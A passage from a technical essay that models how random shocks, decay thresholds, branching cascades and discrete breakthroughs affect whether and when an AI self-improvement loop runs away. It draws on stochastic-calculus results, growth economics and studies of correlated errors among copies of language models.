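That is hard to believe of knowledge published and stored in code. Some loss is possible, for instance when a company closes without publishing its methods or when regulators ban a technique. But the decline in the equation comes only from the symmetry of Brownian motion, in which shocks are as likely to reduce knowledge as to add to it. If A can never fall below its starting level, every path gets another chance after a series of bad shocks, and runaway growth becomes certain (own calculation). The 8 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk that a real loop fizzles out. A better estimate would have to include a cause of decline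 or let A improve only in upward jumps.

### A model of AI with stronger noise

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, adds noise to a model of AI directly. At first human engineers improve AI, which grows exponentially. Once AI matches them it takes over the engineering, and its growth rate becomes proportional to its own level, so ψ = 1. With noise, the second stage follows

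dA = kA² dt + σA² dW

Since the noise and the drift rise together, this is the case of fluctuating research productivity, with m = 2. Kendiukhov simulated the equation over 200 periods. With k = 0.05 and σ = 0.05, some runs exploded at widely varying times, for example after about 26, 85 and 180 periods, and others did not explode. He says that growth without noise explodes after 25 periods, though the formula 1/(kA₀) gives 20 if A starts at 1. With k = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, he shows growth that does not explode within 200 periods, while growth without noise explodes after 100.

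He concludes that large enough volatility can "cancel the singularity", and observes that high volatility can make this kind of growth look exponential. But he concedes that a very large finite explosion might have the same practical effects as an infinite one.

Kendiukhov uses Itô's formula, and under that convention his conclusion about infinity is too weak. His noise exponent of 2 is above the dividing line of 1.5, so his process never reaches infinity if σ is above zero. Mao, Marion and Renshaw (2002) had already proved this in *Environmental Brownian noise suppresses explosions in population dynamics* for a family of population models that includes his equation. They call the result potentially counter-intuitive, since even the slightest noise prevents an explosion that would otherwise happen at a known date.

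Mao and colleagues attribute this to the shocks growing faster than the drift as the population grows. When the population is small, growth dominates. Once it is large enough, a single bad shock wipes out more than growth has recently added, and sooner or later one causes a "catastrophic population crash". Their simulated populations stay near a low level most of the time, with occasional upward surges.

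The theorem also covers several populations that help one another grow. In one example, two species that both start at 1 would explode together after 0.69 time units without noise, but noise prevents this as long as each species has some that scales with its own size. The example resembles the network of research sectors that Davidson and colleagues studied, in which chips and software can run away together when neither could alone.

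Later work has extended the result. Wu and Hu's *Suppression and stabilisation of noise* shows that suitable noise prevents explosions whatever power of the quantity growth follows. This agrees with the rule above, since one can always choose m larger than 1 + ψ/2. *Stochastic Population Dynamics Driven by Levy Noise* (2011) finds that Brownian noise still suppresses explosions when the population also makes random jumps.

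In Kendiukhov's process, A keeps returning to every level, however high or low, because the scale function is infinite at both ends. In the long run, A spends half its time above 15 with his first set of parameters and half its time above 0.75 with the second (own calculation). The second median is below the starting level of 1, which explains why he saw no explosion in that case.

The exact equation has no explosions, so those in his first simulation must be either surges that exceeded the largest number the computer could store or errors from the time step. Steps of one period, for example, would be far too coarse at high levels of A. From A = 100, the next step would more than double A about four times in five and send it below zero about one time in nine, although A never falls below zero in the exact equation (own calculation).

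### Two conventions for the same noise

The size of a shock depends on A, but A changes during the shock, and the equation doesn't specify which value to use. The Itô convention uses the value just before the shock, while the Stratonovich convention uses the average of the values before and after it.

Suppose A is 100 and a 10 per cent gain is followed by a 10 per cent loss. Under Itô, the gain is 10 per cent of 100 and the loss is 10 per cent of 110, so A ends at 99. Under Stratonovich, each change is 10 per cent of the average of A's values before and after it, so A rises by 10.5 to 110.5 and then falls by the same amount to exactly 100. Over many shocks, these 1 per cent losses under Itô add up to the half-variance term that lowers median growth.

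Any Stratonovich equation can be rewritten as an Itô equation by adding ½mσ²A^(2m−1) to the drift. For proportional noise, the added term is ½σ²A. This is equivalent to outside growth at the rate σ²/2, which is just enough to make runaway growth certain, so the chance of runaway growth in the earlier example rises from 92 per cent to 100 per cent.

The effect on Kendiukhov's equation is greater. Under Stratonovich the ordinary rules of calculus apply, and the equation has the solution

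1/A(t) = 1/A₀ − kt − σW(t)

Here 1/A is a random walk with a steady downward drift, so it is certain to reach zero, and A is infinite when it does. For k = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and A₀ = 1, the mean time to explosion is 100 periods, the same as without noise, and the standard deviation is also 100. Half the paths explode within 68 periods, and about 11 per cent last longer than 200 (own calculation). The table gives the full comparison for ψ = 1.

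| Noise exponent | Result under Itô | Result under Stratonovich |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 (fixed percentage shocks) | A runs away or sinks towards zero | A runs away with certainty |
| m = 1.5 (independent discoveries) | A runs away with certainty if θ exceeds σ²/2, otherwise never | A runs away with certainty |
| m = 2 (fluctuating research productivity) | A never reaches infinity but passes every finite level | A runs away with certainty |

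*Own calculation from Feller's test, with no outside growth and θ above zero.*

Kendiukhov's first simulation fits the Itô interpretation much better than the Stratonovich one. With k = 0.05 and σ = 0.05, growth under the Stratonovich interpretation would explode after 20 periods on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so explosions after 85 or 180 periods would practically never happen (own calculation).

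*Itô versus Stratonovich calculus in random population growth* (Braumann, 2007) examines this disagreement in models of populations with proportional noise. The "average" growth rate in the equation is the arithmetic average under Itô and the geometric average, which follows the typical path, under Stratonovich. Researchers had assumed it meant the same thing under both conventions. Once the modeller specifies which average is meant, both give the same solution.

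AI modellers can only partly use the same remedy. Suppose a forecaster estimates from yearly changes in ln A that the typical growth rate is 5 per cent, with σ = 0.2. The arithmetic average is then 7 per cent. Runaway growth is certain if the geometric average is proportional to A, but has a 97 per cent chance if the arithmetic average is (own calculation). The two laws give the same growth rates at today's level of A but different ones at lower levels, where there may be no data.

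### Which convention suits research shocks

Real shocks are spread over time. A chip shortage lasts for months, and so does the run of easy gains after a good idea. In 1965, Eugene Wong and Moshe Zakai proved that when smooth fluctuations drive an ordinary differential equation, its solutions approach those of the Stratonovich equation as the fluctuations get shorter. *Parameter Estimation, Model Reduction and Quantum Filtering* (2009) takes this to mean that approximating any physical process with white noise leads to the Stratonovich equation.

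Delay can reverse that conclusion. According to *On the Interpretation of Stratonovich Calculus* (2014), Itô is the right description when feedback takes much longer to act than a fluctuation lasts. In AI research, a fluctuation can be a lucky spell when a new method offers easy gains. If the method makes AI researchers more productive before the spell ends, the luck compounds, as Stratonovich assumes. Itô applies if the better model arrives only after the spell has ended, because the luck then acts on the old value of A.

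Luck in single experiments lasts days or weeks, which is shorter than the months it takes to design and train a new AI model, so Itô is a reasonable choice for it. A two-year chip shortage, or a new paradigm that brings gains for several years, lasts longer than one cycle of the feedback loop and is closer to Stratonovich. A realistic growth model would probably include both kinds of noise.

Neither convention is reliable near an explosion. The Itô convention rules out infinity in Kendiukhov's equation only if independent shocks keep arriving however short the doubling time becomes, but real shocks have some minimum duration. If delays shrink along with the doubling time, every shock eventually lasts longer than a doubling, and the loop can explode while a favorable shock lasts. If the delays do not shrink, Ord's argument about generation times rules out an explosion with or without noise.

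The Stratonovich convention also has a consequence that few people would accept in a model of research. Under it, Kendiukhov's equation explodes with certainty even when k is zero, meaning that AI contributes nothing to research on average (own calculation). The convention adds a term to the drift, σ²A³, that grows faster than the feedback and causes the explosion by itself.

Physicists have met the same problem. *Recent results on multiplicative noise* describes a transition to order that noise causes under the Stratonovich interpretation but not under the Itô interpretation.

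### Noise that brings explosions about

In other models, noise causes explosions. Fernández Bonder and Groisman (2008), in *Time-space white noise eliminates global solutions in reaction diffusion equations*, studied a quantity that spreads along a line, drains away at both ends and grows faster the more of it there is. Without noise, a small starting amount drains away and a large one explodes. They proved that with noise of constant size (m = 0), the quantity is certain to explode from any non-negative start.

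At the core of their proof, they apply Feller's test to a one-dimensional equation with decay, accelerating growth and constant noise. The noise keeps moving the system around its resting state until a large enough disturbance carries it to the region where growth exceeds decay. This can take a long time. In one simulation that started from zero, the peak value was 5.6 at time 1 and 3.4 at time 50. It then rose to 15.5 at time 72.0 and to about two trillion by time 72.5.

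Here the noise only triggers the explosion, and the feedback then drives it. Fernández Bonder and Groisman describe Mao and colleagues' result as similar but in the opposite direction. The two results are consistent because, at high levels, constant noise becomes negligible compared with growth, while noise proportional to the square of the quantity becomes dominant. Constant noise also keeps acting when the quantity is near zero, whereas proportional noise fades. In AI research, human discoveries could act as constant noise because they do not depend on how good AI already is.

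Lv, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Impacts of noise on ordinary differential equations*, report that noise "can induce singularities" without any feedback. They combined a drift that pushes the quantity down with noise that grows as a power of the quantity. The reported singularities occur when the noise exponent is above a threshold which, in the notation used here, is again 1 + ψ/2. But their proof shows that the mean of the square of the quantity becomes infinite, which does not by itself show that the quantity does.

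In the equation of Lv and colleagues, the mean can be infinite while every path stays finite, because rare paths climb high enough. With a downward drift, the scale function grows without limit, so Feller's test shows that no path reaches infinity (own calculation). Lee makes the general point that noise cannot by itself cause an explosion in one dimension under Itô. Lv and colleagues label one of their simulated paths as going to infinity, but it must be a large, finite surge or an error from the time step.

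Fernández Bonder and Groisman warn of the opposite error, in which a simulation with a fixed time step misses real explosions because each step adds only a finite amount. They shorten the step as the solution grows. A modeller who adds noise to an AI takeoff model would need to do the same and check the result against Feller's test where it applies.

### Reaching infinity and crossing a dangerous level

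AI can be dangerous at a finite level of capability, so the practical question is how soon A passes some level, such as a hundred or a thousand times its present value. With proportional noise, the chance that A ever passes such a level is almost the same as the chance of runaway growth. In the example with a 92 per cent chance of runaway growth, the chance of ever reaching ten times the starting level is also 92 per cent, because a path that gets that far is almost certain to keep going (own calculation).

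When the noise is proportional to A², the answers differ. The table gives the mean time that Kendiukhov's process takes to first reach a given level. Under the Stratonovich interpretation, this mean time is the same as the time without noise.

| Multiple of starting level | k = 0.05, no noise or Stratonovich | k = 0.05, σ = 0.05, Itô | k = 0.01, no noise or Stratonovich | k = 0.01, σ = 0.1, Itô |
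|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 770 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 27 | 99 | 5,500 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 52 | 100 | 51,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 25,000 | 100 | 50 million |
| infinity | 20 | never | 100 | never |

*Own calculation of mean times in periods, with A starting at 1.*

The growth rate, kA, exceeds half the variance, ½σ²A², only while A is below 2k/σ². That level is 40 for the first set of parameters and 2 for the second. Up to that level, the growth term mostly determines how A moves, and a path usually reaches a given value not much later than it would without noise. Far above it, A behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A path has about one chance in ten of rising tenfold before it crashes, so each further factor of ten takes about ten times as long.

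Kendiukhov's claim therefore holds for finite levels to a degree that depends on σ, although the size of σ does not affect whether A reaches infinity. If the dangerous level is a hundred times the present one, the weaker noise delays reaching it on average from about 20 periods to 27, which gives little protection, while the stronger noise delays it from 99 periods to 5,500.

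## Chance takeoffs and chance failures near a threshold

Without noise, a loop with a feedback exponent above zero runs away however small it is at the start. That is no longer true if the system also loses part of what it has built. Suppose that A loses a fixed fraction δ (delta) each year:

dA/dt = θA^(1+ψ) − δA

The feedback raises A at the proportional rate θA^ψ, which increases with A, while the rate of loss stays at δ. The two rates are equal at the threshold A = (δ/θ)^(1/ψ). Above it, growth in A strengthens the feedback, which leads to runaway growth. Below it, A shrinks towards zero as the feedback weakens further.

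Takeoff and failure are both slow near the threshold. The gap between A^(−ψ), which falls as A rises, and its threshold value grows exponentially at rate ψδ. With ψ = 1 and a loss rate δ of 2 per cent a year, the gap doubles about every 35 years. A system that starts at twice the threshold explodes after 35 years, but one that starts 1 per cent above it takes 231 years (own calculation).

The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses this equation as the starting point for a model of the world economy. He also simulates a larger, deterministic version with four inputs: technology, capital, population and human capital (people's skills and education). Each input receives a share of output and loses a fixed fraction a year, from 0.1 per cent for technology to 3 per cent for capital. He runs this version twice, starting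 population at 1 and the other three inputs at a shared lower value. When that value is 0.03117, the economy barely changes for a very long time and then explodes around the year 1800, a date Roodman arranged by choosing the starting value. When it is 0.03107, a third of one per cent lower, losses outweigh growth and the economy stagnates permanently.

With four inputs, no general formula shows whether or when growth will explode, so Roodman had to run the simulation to find out. He gives this as one reason to use a random model with a single variable instead. Such a model can imitate a deterministic system whose outcome depends on details that nobody can measure, so some of the noise represents ignorance of those details rather than luck.

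Roodman also shows that an economy is unlikely to stay at the balance point. In his example, the balance would be stable only if each 1 per cent gain in technology made further investment in technology at least 9 per cent less productive. He estimates the figure at about 3 per cent for the United States, using data from 1930 to 2015. The result depends on his assumption that higher output increases every input, including population. That assumption does not hold for a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

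### The odds of a takeoff

With noise, the starting level no longer settles the outcome. For ψ = 1 and shocks that are the same percentage of A at every level, the equation is

dA = (θA² − δA) dt + σA dW

Under the Itô convention, the scale function from Feller's test has the slope x^(2δ/σ²) e^(−2θx/σ²) at level x. The area under this curve is finite, so every path either explodes or sinks towards zero. The chance of an explosion is the share of the area that lies below the starting level. If δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, the exponent 2δ/σ² equals 1 and the integral is simple. Writing u for the starting level as a multiple of the threshold,

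chance of takeoff = 1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)

With noise, the chance of takeoff is 9 per cent from half the threshold, 26 per cent from the threshold and 59 per cent from twice the threshold. Without noise, a start 1 per cent above the threshold leads to an explosion and a start 1 per cent below it leads to decline. With noise, the chances of takeoff from those two starts are 27 and 26 per cent (own calculation).

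A path that starts at the threshold has a less than even chance of taking off because noise lowers typical growth by σ²/2, which is 2 per cent a year here. A typical path must start at twice the threshold to stay level. Under the Stratonovich convention, noise does not lower typical growth, and the three chances are 39, 63 and 86 per cent (own calculation).

| Volatility σ | From half the threshold | From the threshold | From twice the threshold |
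|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | stays there | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 43% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 26% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 14% | 28% |

*Own calculation of the chance of takeoff under the Itô convention, with ψ = 1 and a loss of 2 per cent a year.*

Noise therefore raises the risk of runaway growth below the threshold and lowers it above. Below the threshold, takeoff requires a run of lucky shocks, which can't happen without noise. But too much noise lowers the chance of takeoff again, because noise also reduces typical growth. At σ = 0.4, it takes 8 per cent a year off. Keeping A at half the threshold would rule out takeoff in the deterministic model, but at σ = 0.2 it leaves a risk of about one in eleven.

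The odds depend on δ and σ² only through their ratio. A loop that loses capability at a rate of 0.5 a year, with σ = 1, has the same chances as the slow one with σ = 0.2, but reaches its outcome 25 times sooner.

All of these figures apply only if failure is permanent. If A cannot fall below some floor, such as a core of published knowledge, takeoff is again certain but can take a very long time. With δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, a system that starts at its floor takes an average of 200 years to explode if the floor is half the threshold, 600 years if it is a quarter, and 3,000 years if it is a tenth (own calculation).

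### Epidemics and the escape from stagnation

For most of history, incomes and population hardly grew, and then both rose quickly within a few generations. Lagerlöf (2001), in *From Malthus to Modern Growth*, attributes this takeoff to a chance run of mild epidemics.

In his model, parents decide how many children to have and how much time to spend teaching them. An epidemic of random severity then kills some of the children. Epidemics are as likely to be severe in late periods as in early ones, but they kill more people when the population is denser, because disease spreads more easily, and fewer when it has more human capital. People who live close together also pass on skills more effectively, and this is the feedback that can lead to growth.

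If every epidemic were severe, the economy would have a stable state of stagnation, because any increase in population would raise the death rate and bring the population back down. It would also have a threshold beyond which people know enough to control epidemics and growth continues. If every epidemic were mild, the economy would have no stable state of stagnation.

Real epidemics vary in severity, so the economy stays near the trap until several mild ones come in a row. Population and skills then grow together. If a severe epidemic arrives before the economy has crossed the threshold, the economy falls back, and the epidemic may kill especially many people because the population is denser. Lagerlöf suggests that the Black Death may have set Europe back in this way. Once the economy is past the threshold, epidemics of the same size do less and less damage. Later, parents find it worthwhile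 to have fewer children and educate them, and income growth speeds up again.

In the simulation, a generation lasts 35 years and stagnation lasts for 120 to 130 generations, or more than 4,000 years. Lagerlöf answers "yes and no" to whether the industrial revolution was inevitable, because the economy is certain to escape stagnation eventually but the date depends on chance. In the published version, *From Malthus to Modern Growth* (2003), he finds that economies with identical parameters can escape thousands of generations apart.

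The certainty comes partly from his assumptions, since he chose the range of epidemics so that escape would be possible under the mildest and impossible under the worst. As in the model, death rates in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe became steadier as they fell. This supports the idea that knowledge protects against shocks, but it is little evidence of whether luck set the date of the takeoff.

Lagerlöf's economy differs from the equation with proportional noise in two ways that both favour takeoff. After bad luck it returns to a stable low level instead of sinking towards zero, and the shocks weaken as it advances. An AI loop would resemble it if better AI also made research more robust to shocks, for example by finding substitutes for scarce chips.

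Even the direction of a shock's effect can depend on the model. In one account, the plague delays the escape from poverty. *The Three Horsemen of Riches* instead treats the Black Death as the event that moved Europe to a richer steady state. It argues that the plague raised wages, that people with higher wages bought more urban goods, and that cities grew as a result.

### Whether England was first by luck

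If takeoffs depend on chance, the place that takes off first need not have had the best odds. Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a draft of an article published in 1977, applies this argument to why England industrialised before France. Historians had offered many explanations, such as English farming, science, demand and personality. Crafts argues that they mostly inferred England's advantages from the fact that it came first.

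Crafts narrows the question to two cotton-spinning machines that many historians regard as decisive, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. Invention is a search whose result and timing are uncertain. Economic conditions affect how many people search and where they look, but do not determine when someone succeeds. A statistical model of the date of invention would therefore need an error term as well as a list of causes. With only one industrial revolution to study, nobody can separate the effect of chance from the effects of those causes. Crafts compares this with a football match in which the small club Walsall beat Arsenal 2–0, which did not show that Walsall would win most of a long series.

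The evidence he collects makes a French lead seem possible. The economist Walt Rostow estimated that income per head grew 27 per cent in France and 29 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1780, while French industrial output grew faster than Britain's. French inventors came very close to inventing Hargreaves's machine at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s.

Crafts also explains how a little luck can turn into a large lead. One decisive invention may greatly raise the chance of the next, so a country could be far ahead in 1790 without having had better odds in 1740. The later lead is therefore poor evidence about the starting conditions. Where the takeoff happened is also a separate question from why it happened in the eighteenth century. The probability that somebody in Europe would make the inventions before 1800 could have been close to 1 even though the place and the exact date were undetermined.

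He does not claim that the industrial revolution was pure accident or that France was the more likely leader. The debate continued for decades, and the historian David Landes was still answering him in *Some further thoughts on accident in history* (1995).

Voigtländer and Voth (2006), in *Why England?*, estimate the role of chance using a model in which industrialisation happens with some probability. They conclude that Britain's early escape from stagnation was only partly due to chance. In their model, France had a less than 25 per cent probability of industrialising faster than Britain, and China had a minimal chance of escaping stagnation. One reason for the difference is that limits on fertility raised incomes, and higher incomes made industrialisation more likely.

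These odds do not fully answer Crafts. *Why England?* fits its parameters to the English economy of 1700 and the transition that followed, so it relies on the single outcome that he thought could not reveal the odds. Still, the two positions are closer than they look, because a probability of up to one in four leaves a lot of room for luck, and Crafts never denied that conditions could favour one country.

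### Chain reactions of ideas

The historian François Crouzet, whom Crafts quotes, thought that favourable conditions in England had built up to a "critical mass" and set off a chain reaction. A branching process describes precisely how chance affects a chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads directly to a random number of further improvements, averaging R, and that each of those leads to more in the same way. The simplest assumption is that these numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events.

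Let q be the probability that a cascade started by one idea eventually stops. It stops only if every cascade started by its direct successors also stops. For a Poisson distribution this gives

q = e^(−R(1−q))

If R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1 and every cascade ends. At R = 1.2, q is 0.69, so a single idea has a 31 per cent chance of starting an endless cascade. With ten independent ideas, the chance that at least one does so is 98 per cent.

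Even when R is above the critical value of 1, a single idea can fail, and failure is more likely than success until R reaches about 1.39 (own calculation). But failures come early, and at R = 1.2 the cascades that stop contain fewer than six improvements on average (own calculation). Luck therefore matters most when the loop is just starting or depends on a handful of ideas. Pursuing many ideas in parallel gives good protection only if they are independent. If one company funds them all, they can all stop when its money runs out.

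Below the critical value, cascades end, but just below it they can produce large bursts of progress first. Their average size is 1/(1 − R), and the variance is R/(1 − R)³. At R = 0.9 the average is 10 improvements and the standard deviation is 30. More than half of all cascades stop after one or two improvements, while about 1.7 per cent reach at least a hundred. These large cascades contain roughly a third of all the improvements (own calculation). At R = 0.99 the average is 100 and the standard deviation is almost 1,000.

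Bursts are harder to see when many cascades run at once. With 10,000 independent starting ideas at R = 0.9, the total number of improvements has a standard deviation of only 3 per cent of its average (own calculation). A burst across the whole field would need a few unusually important ideas, or a common cause that raised R for all the cascades. It would also need a feedback loop with a strength near the critical value. Cunningham and colleagues put the strength of current AI loops at a little under 0.6. If R were 0.6, the average cascade would contain only 2.5 improvements.

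The critical value of R plays the same role as 1 does for Burtsev's reproduction number, but the branching process leaves out time and the increasing difficulty of research. An endless cascade at R = 1.2 grows by 20 per cent per generation on average, which is runaway growth only under Ord's condition that the generations get shorter fast enough. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, R falls as the cascade goes on, so a cascade that began with R above 1 can still die out.

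### What could decay in AI

The threshold model requires some of A to be lost over time, but software knowledge survives in papers and code, so the source of that loss is not obvious. In Roodman's illustration, technology depreciates by only 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, any feedback that raised A by more than 0.1 per cent a year would be above the threshold, so the threshold would hardly matter.

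Chips fail and become too expensive to run, so research capacity, which is computing power times software efficiency, can shrink even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a developer stops buying chips and its stock falls at a rate of c a year. With ψ = 1, research capacity then follows exactly the equation with decay, with c in place of δ. At the threshold, software efficiency grows as fast as the stock of chips shrinks.

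If c and σ are both 0.2, the chance of takeoff is 1.4 per cent when software starts growing at 0.1 a year, 42 per cent at 0.2 and 99 per cent at 0.4. A failed takeoff would level off instead of sinking like the paths in the earlier equation. Without noise, a loop that starts at 0.1 a year levels off after doubling its software efficiency, because too few chips remain for further research (own calculations).

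If λ = 1, the loop runs away only if software grows faster than c/ψ a year, so a smaller feedback exponent ψ raises the threshold. With a fixed stock of chips, a loop with r = 1.25 (ψ = 0.2) and an initial growth rate of 1 a year explodes after five years. If the stock shrinks at 0.2 a year, the same loop starts exactly at the threshold, so its growth rate stays at 1 and it never explodes (own calculation).

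A shrinking budget reduces computing power, just as ageing hardware does. Investors may also withdraw after a disappointing year, so bad luck in research can reduce the number of chips and make recovery harder. A lucky year can attract money and push a loop over the threshold.

Harder problems resemble decay less closely, because they slow the growth of A without reducing A itself, and the exponent ψ already includes them. They can still create a threshold if AI can take over the difficult parts of research only once A reaches some higher level. ψ would then be negative below that level and positive above it. Such a threshold would delay a takeoff but not prevent it, because in the Jones equation even a fixed team of human researchers keeps raising A without limit, though ever more slowly (own calculation).

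Growth from outside the feedback loop weakens the case for a threshold at present. The equation has a threshold only if losses exceed the growth that human research and new investment would produce without any feedback. As long as software efficiency roughly triples each year and companies keep adding chips, there is no net loss and therefore no threshold. One would appear only if outside support fell so far that the loop had to sustain itself, which might happen after a collapse in funding or a long ban on new chips.

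## Breakthroughs, dry spells and interruptions to research

Most of the calculations so far model chance as Brownian motion, which acts at every instant and is as likely to lower capability as to raise it. Research rarely works like that. A laboratory may go months without a useful result and then find a method that improves every later model. During those months A grows more slowly but does not fall, and with the discovery it jumps. Interruptions also vary in how many laboratories they affect and how long they last. A single value of σ cannot represent these differences, some of which change whether growth can run away.

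### Improvements that arrive one at a time

*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, published by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in 1992, sets out the standard growth model with random breakthroughs. Firms in the model pay for research in the hope of an innovation that will let them displace the market leader. Innovations follow a Poisson process, so the chance of one in the coming month depends on the number of researchers but not on the time since the last innovation. Each innovation multiplies productivity by the same factor, γ (gamma). With a constant number of researchers, the logarithm of output follows a random walk with an upward drift.

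Larger innovations raise both the average growth rate and its variance. As in the earlier example of small discoveries, the yearly variance is the average growth rate g times the size of a step, which here is ln γ. The volatility is therefore

σ = √(g ln γ)

At an average growth rate of 1 a year, the volatility σ is 0.83 if each innovation doubles A, 0.31 if each adds 10 per cent, and 0.10 if each adds 1 per cent (own calculation). Many of the earlier examples use a volatility of 0.3, which corresponds to ten or eleven improvements a year of about 10 per cent each.

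Growth in Aghion and Howitt's model cannot run away, because better technology does not add researchers. A simple way to include feedback is to have each improvement raise A by the same amount and the nth improvement arrive at the rate gn². If A starts at 1, the first improvement arrives at the rate g, the second at 4g and the third at 9g. This is the jump version of the loop with ψ = 1.

The average waits are 1/g, 1/(4g), 1/(9g) and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

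mean time to explosion = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/g = π²/(6g) ≈ 1.64/g

The waits are independent, so their variances also add, to (1 + 1/16 + 1/81 + …)/g², or about 1.08/g². The standard deviation is 1.04/g, and the first wait accounts for 92 per cent of the variance.

This process always explodes, unlike a cascade of ideas, which can die out. More generally, if the arrival rate rises as n^(1+ψ), an explosion is certain when ψ is above zero and impossible otherwise. The threshold is the same in the model without chance. There is also no need to choose between the Itô and Stratonovich conventions, because the model specifies the size of each jump directly.

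The spread of explosion dates depends on how large each step is compared with what already exists. The table varies the starting value of n and sets g so that A always starts growing at 1 a year. Without chance, A would explode after exactly one year in every row.

| First improvement raises A by | Starting n | Mean time to explosion (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Standard deviation as share of mean | Share of variance from first wait |
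|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 63% | 92% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.29 | 0.57 | 44% | 76% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 19% | 26% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 6% | 3% |

*Own calculation for improvements that arrive at the rate gn².*

The means are above one year because research speeds up only when an improvement arrives, whereas in the smooth model it speeds up continuously. With weaker feedback, chance variation in the wait is smaller relative to the mean. At ψ = 0.2, with a first improvement that doubles A, the mean is 5.6 years and the standard deviation is 1.2 years (own calculation).

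Chance therefore matters most when few large steps remain. Suppose that the loop cannot start without one particular breakthrough, which takes five years on average. The standard deviation of the wait is also five years, and the wait has a 14 per cent chance of lasting more than ten. If the breakthrough has not come after five years, the expected wait is still another five. If the same progress consists of 25 smaller steps, each with an average wait of a fifth of a year, the standard deviation falls to one year (own calculation). So people who disagree about whether AI needs "one more breakthrough" should also disagree about how widely the possible dates are spread.

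### Research as a search for better ideas

Aghion and Howitt assume that an hour of research has the same chance of success however advanced technology becomes. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why, over four decades, American companies employed many more researchers but obtained no more patents, while productivity grew steadily. He argues that research is a search in which success gets harder as technology advances.

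In Kortum's model, each idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of qualities. An idea is useful only if it beats the best existing way of making the same product. Nobody forgets old techniques, so the frontier never moves back, but fewer draws beat it as it advances.

The arithmetic is the same as for sporting records. Whatever the distribution, the chance that the Nth draw is the best so far is 1/N. Ten draws produce 2.9 records on average, and the next ten produce only 0.7 (own calculation). For records to keep coming at a steady rate, the total number of draws must grow exponentially. This fits with patent counts staying flat while the research workforce grew.

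Steady productivity growth also requires each record to improve on the previous one by the same percentage, on average. Kortum showed in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), that this happens only if ideas follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of ideas better than q falls as q^(−α). A small α means a heavy tail, with a few ideas far better than the rest.

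This means the Jones equation can be derived from random draws. The best of N draws tends to rise as N^(1/α), so β equals α, λ equals 1, and the returns to research, r, equal 1/α. When AI does all the research, growth therefore runs away only if α is below 1 (own calculation). A Pareto distribution with α below 1 has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite. Epoch's central estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4, corresponds to an α of 0.71.

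In a field with a single search, such a tail makes progress very uneven. At r = 1.25, α is 0.8, and half of all records multiply A by more than 2.4. A loop of this kind that starts with a growth rate of 1 per year explodes after 6.25 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 years, while the smooth version explodes after five years (own calculation).

In Kortum's model, this unevenness doesn't affect the economy as a whole, because he assumes infinitely many products, so good luck in some exactly cancels bad luck in others. In the 1994 paper, he calls this a modelling device that lets him treat research as random and the total as deterministic. He also assumes that researchers cannot choose which product their next idea will concern. With 100 equally important lines of research instead of one, each growing at 1 a year, initial volatility would fall from 1.6 to 0.16 (own calculation).

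Kortum says he assumed for simplicity that a success improves one product without helping the search elsewhere, a limitation that matters for AI. He suggests letting successes create general knowledge that shifts the distribution of undiscovered ideas. A discovery that did this would speed up research in many areas for years, so luck in different areas would no longer cancel out. The search model also fits the data incompletely. When Kortum used econometric estimates of how productivity responds to research, industrial research accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of productivity growth.

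### Shocks that average out and shocks that do not

Suppose that N research teams contribute equally to progress and that the yearly luck of each has a standard deviation of s. If their luck is independent, the standard deviation of the average is s/√N, so a hundred teams have a tenth of the noise of one. If the luck of any two teams has a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the average is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

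Adding teams shrinks only the second term. With a hundred teams and ρ = 0.1, the noise is a third of a single team's, rather than the tenth it would be if ρ were zero, and the shared part accounts for 92 per cent of the variance (own calculation). At ρ = 0.7, a hundred teams have 84 per cent of the noise of one.

N teams with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent teams. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, which is 10 at ρ = 0.1 and about 1.4 at ρ = 0.7.

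In a large field, the luck of individual experiments should mostly average out, so most of the noise in total progress should come from shocks that many teams share, such as a change in regulation, a fall in investment or a popular method that turns out to be a dead end. This depends on having many teams that think differently, which may no longer be true once AI does the research.

### Whether copies of one AI researcher make independent errors

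A company could run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how independent copies of a model are in a simple setting. Copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters and forty copies worth about 1.5. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy.

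Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to the stage of training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing models from different developers lowered it to about 0.40. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44.

Letting the copies talk to one another can make their answers even less varied. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave teams of up to thirty agents hard arithmetic word problems. When each agent revised its answers alone, thirty agents gave answers as varied as those of about six independent agents, but when they debated, that number fell to 1.8. Even without debate, much of the variety was in wrong answers, and the number of independent chances of being right had a fixed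 limit, which only teams that mixed model families exceeded.

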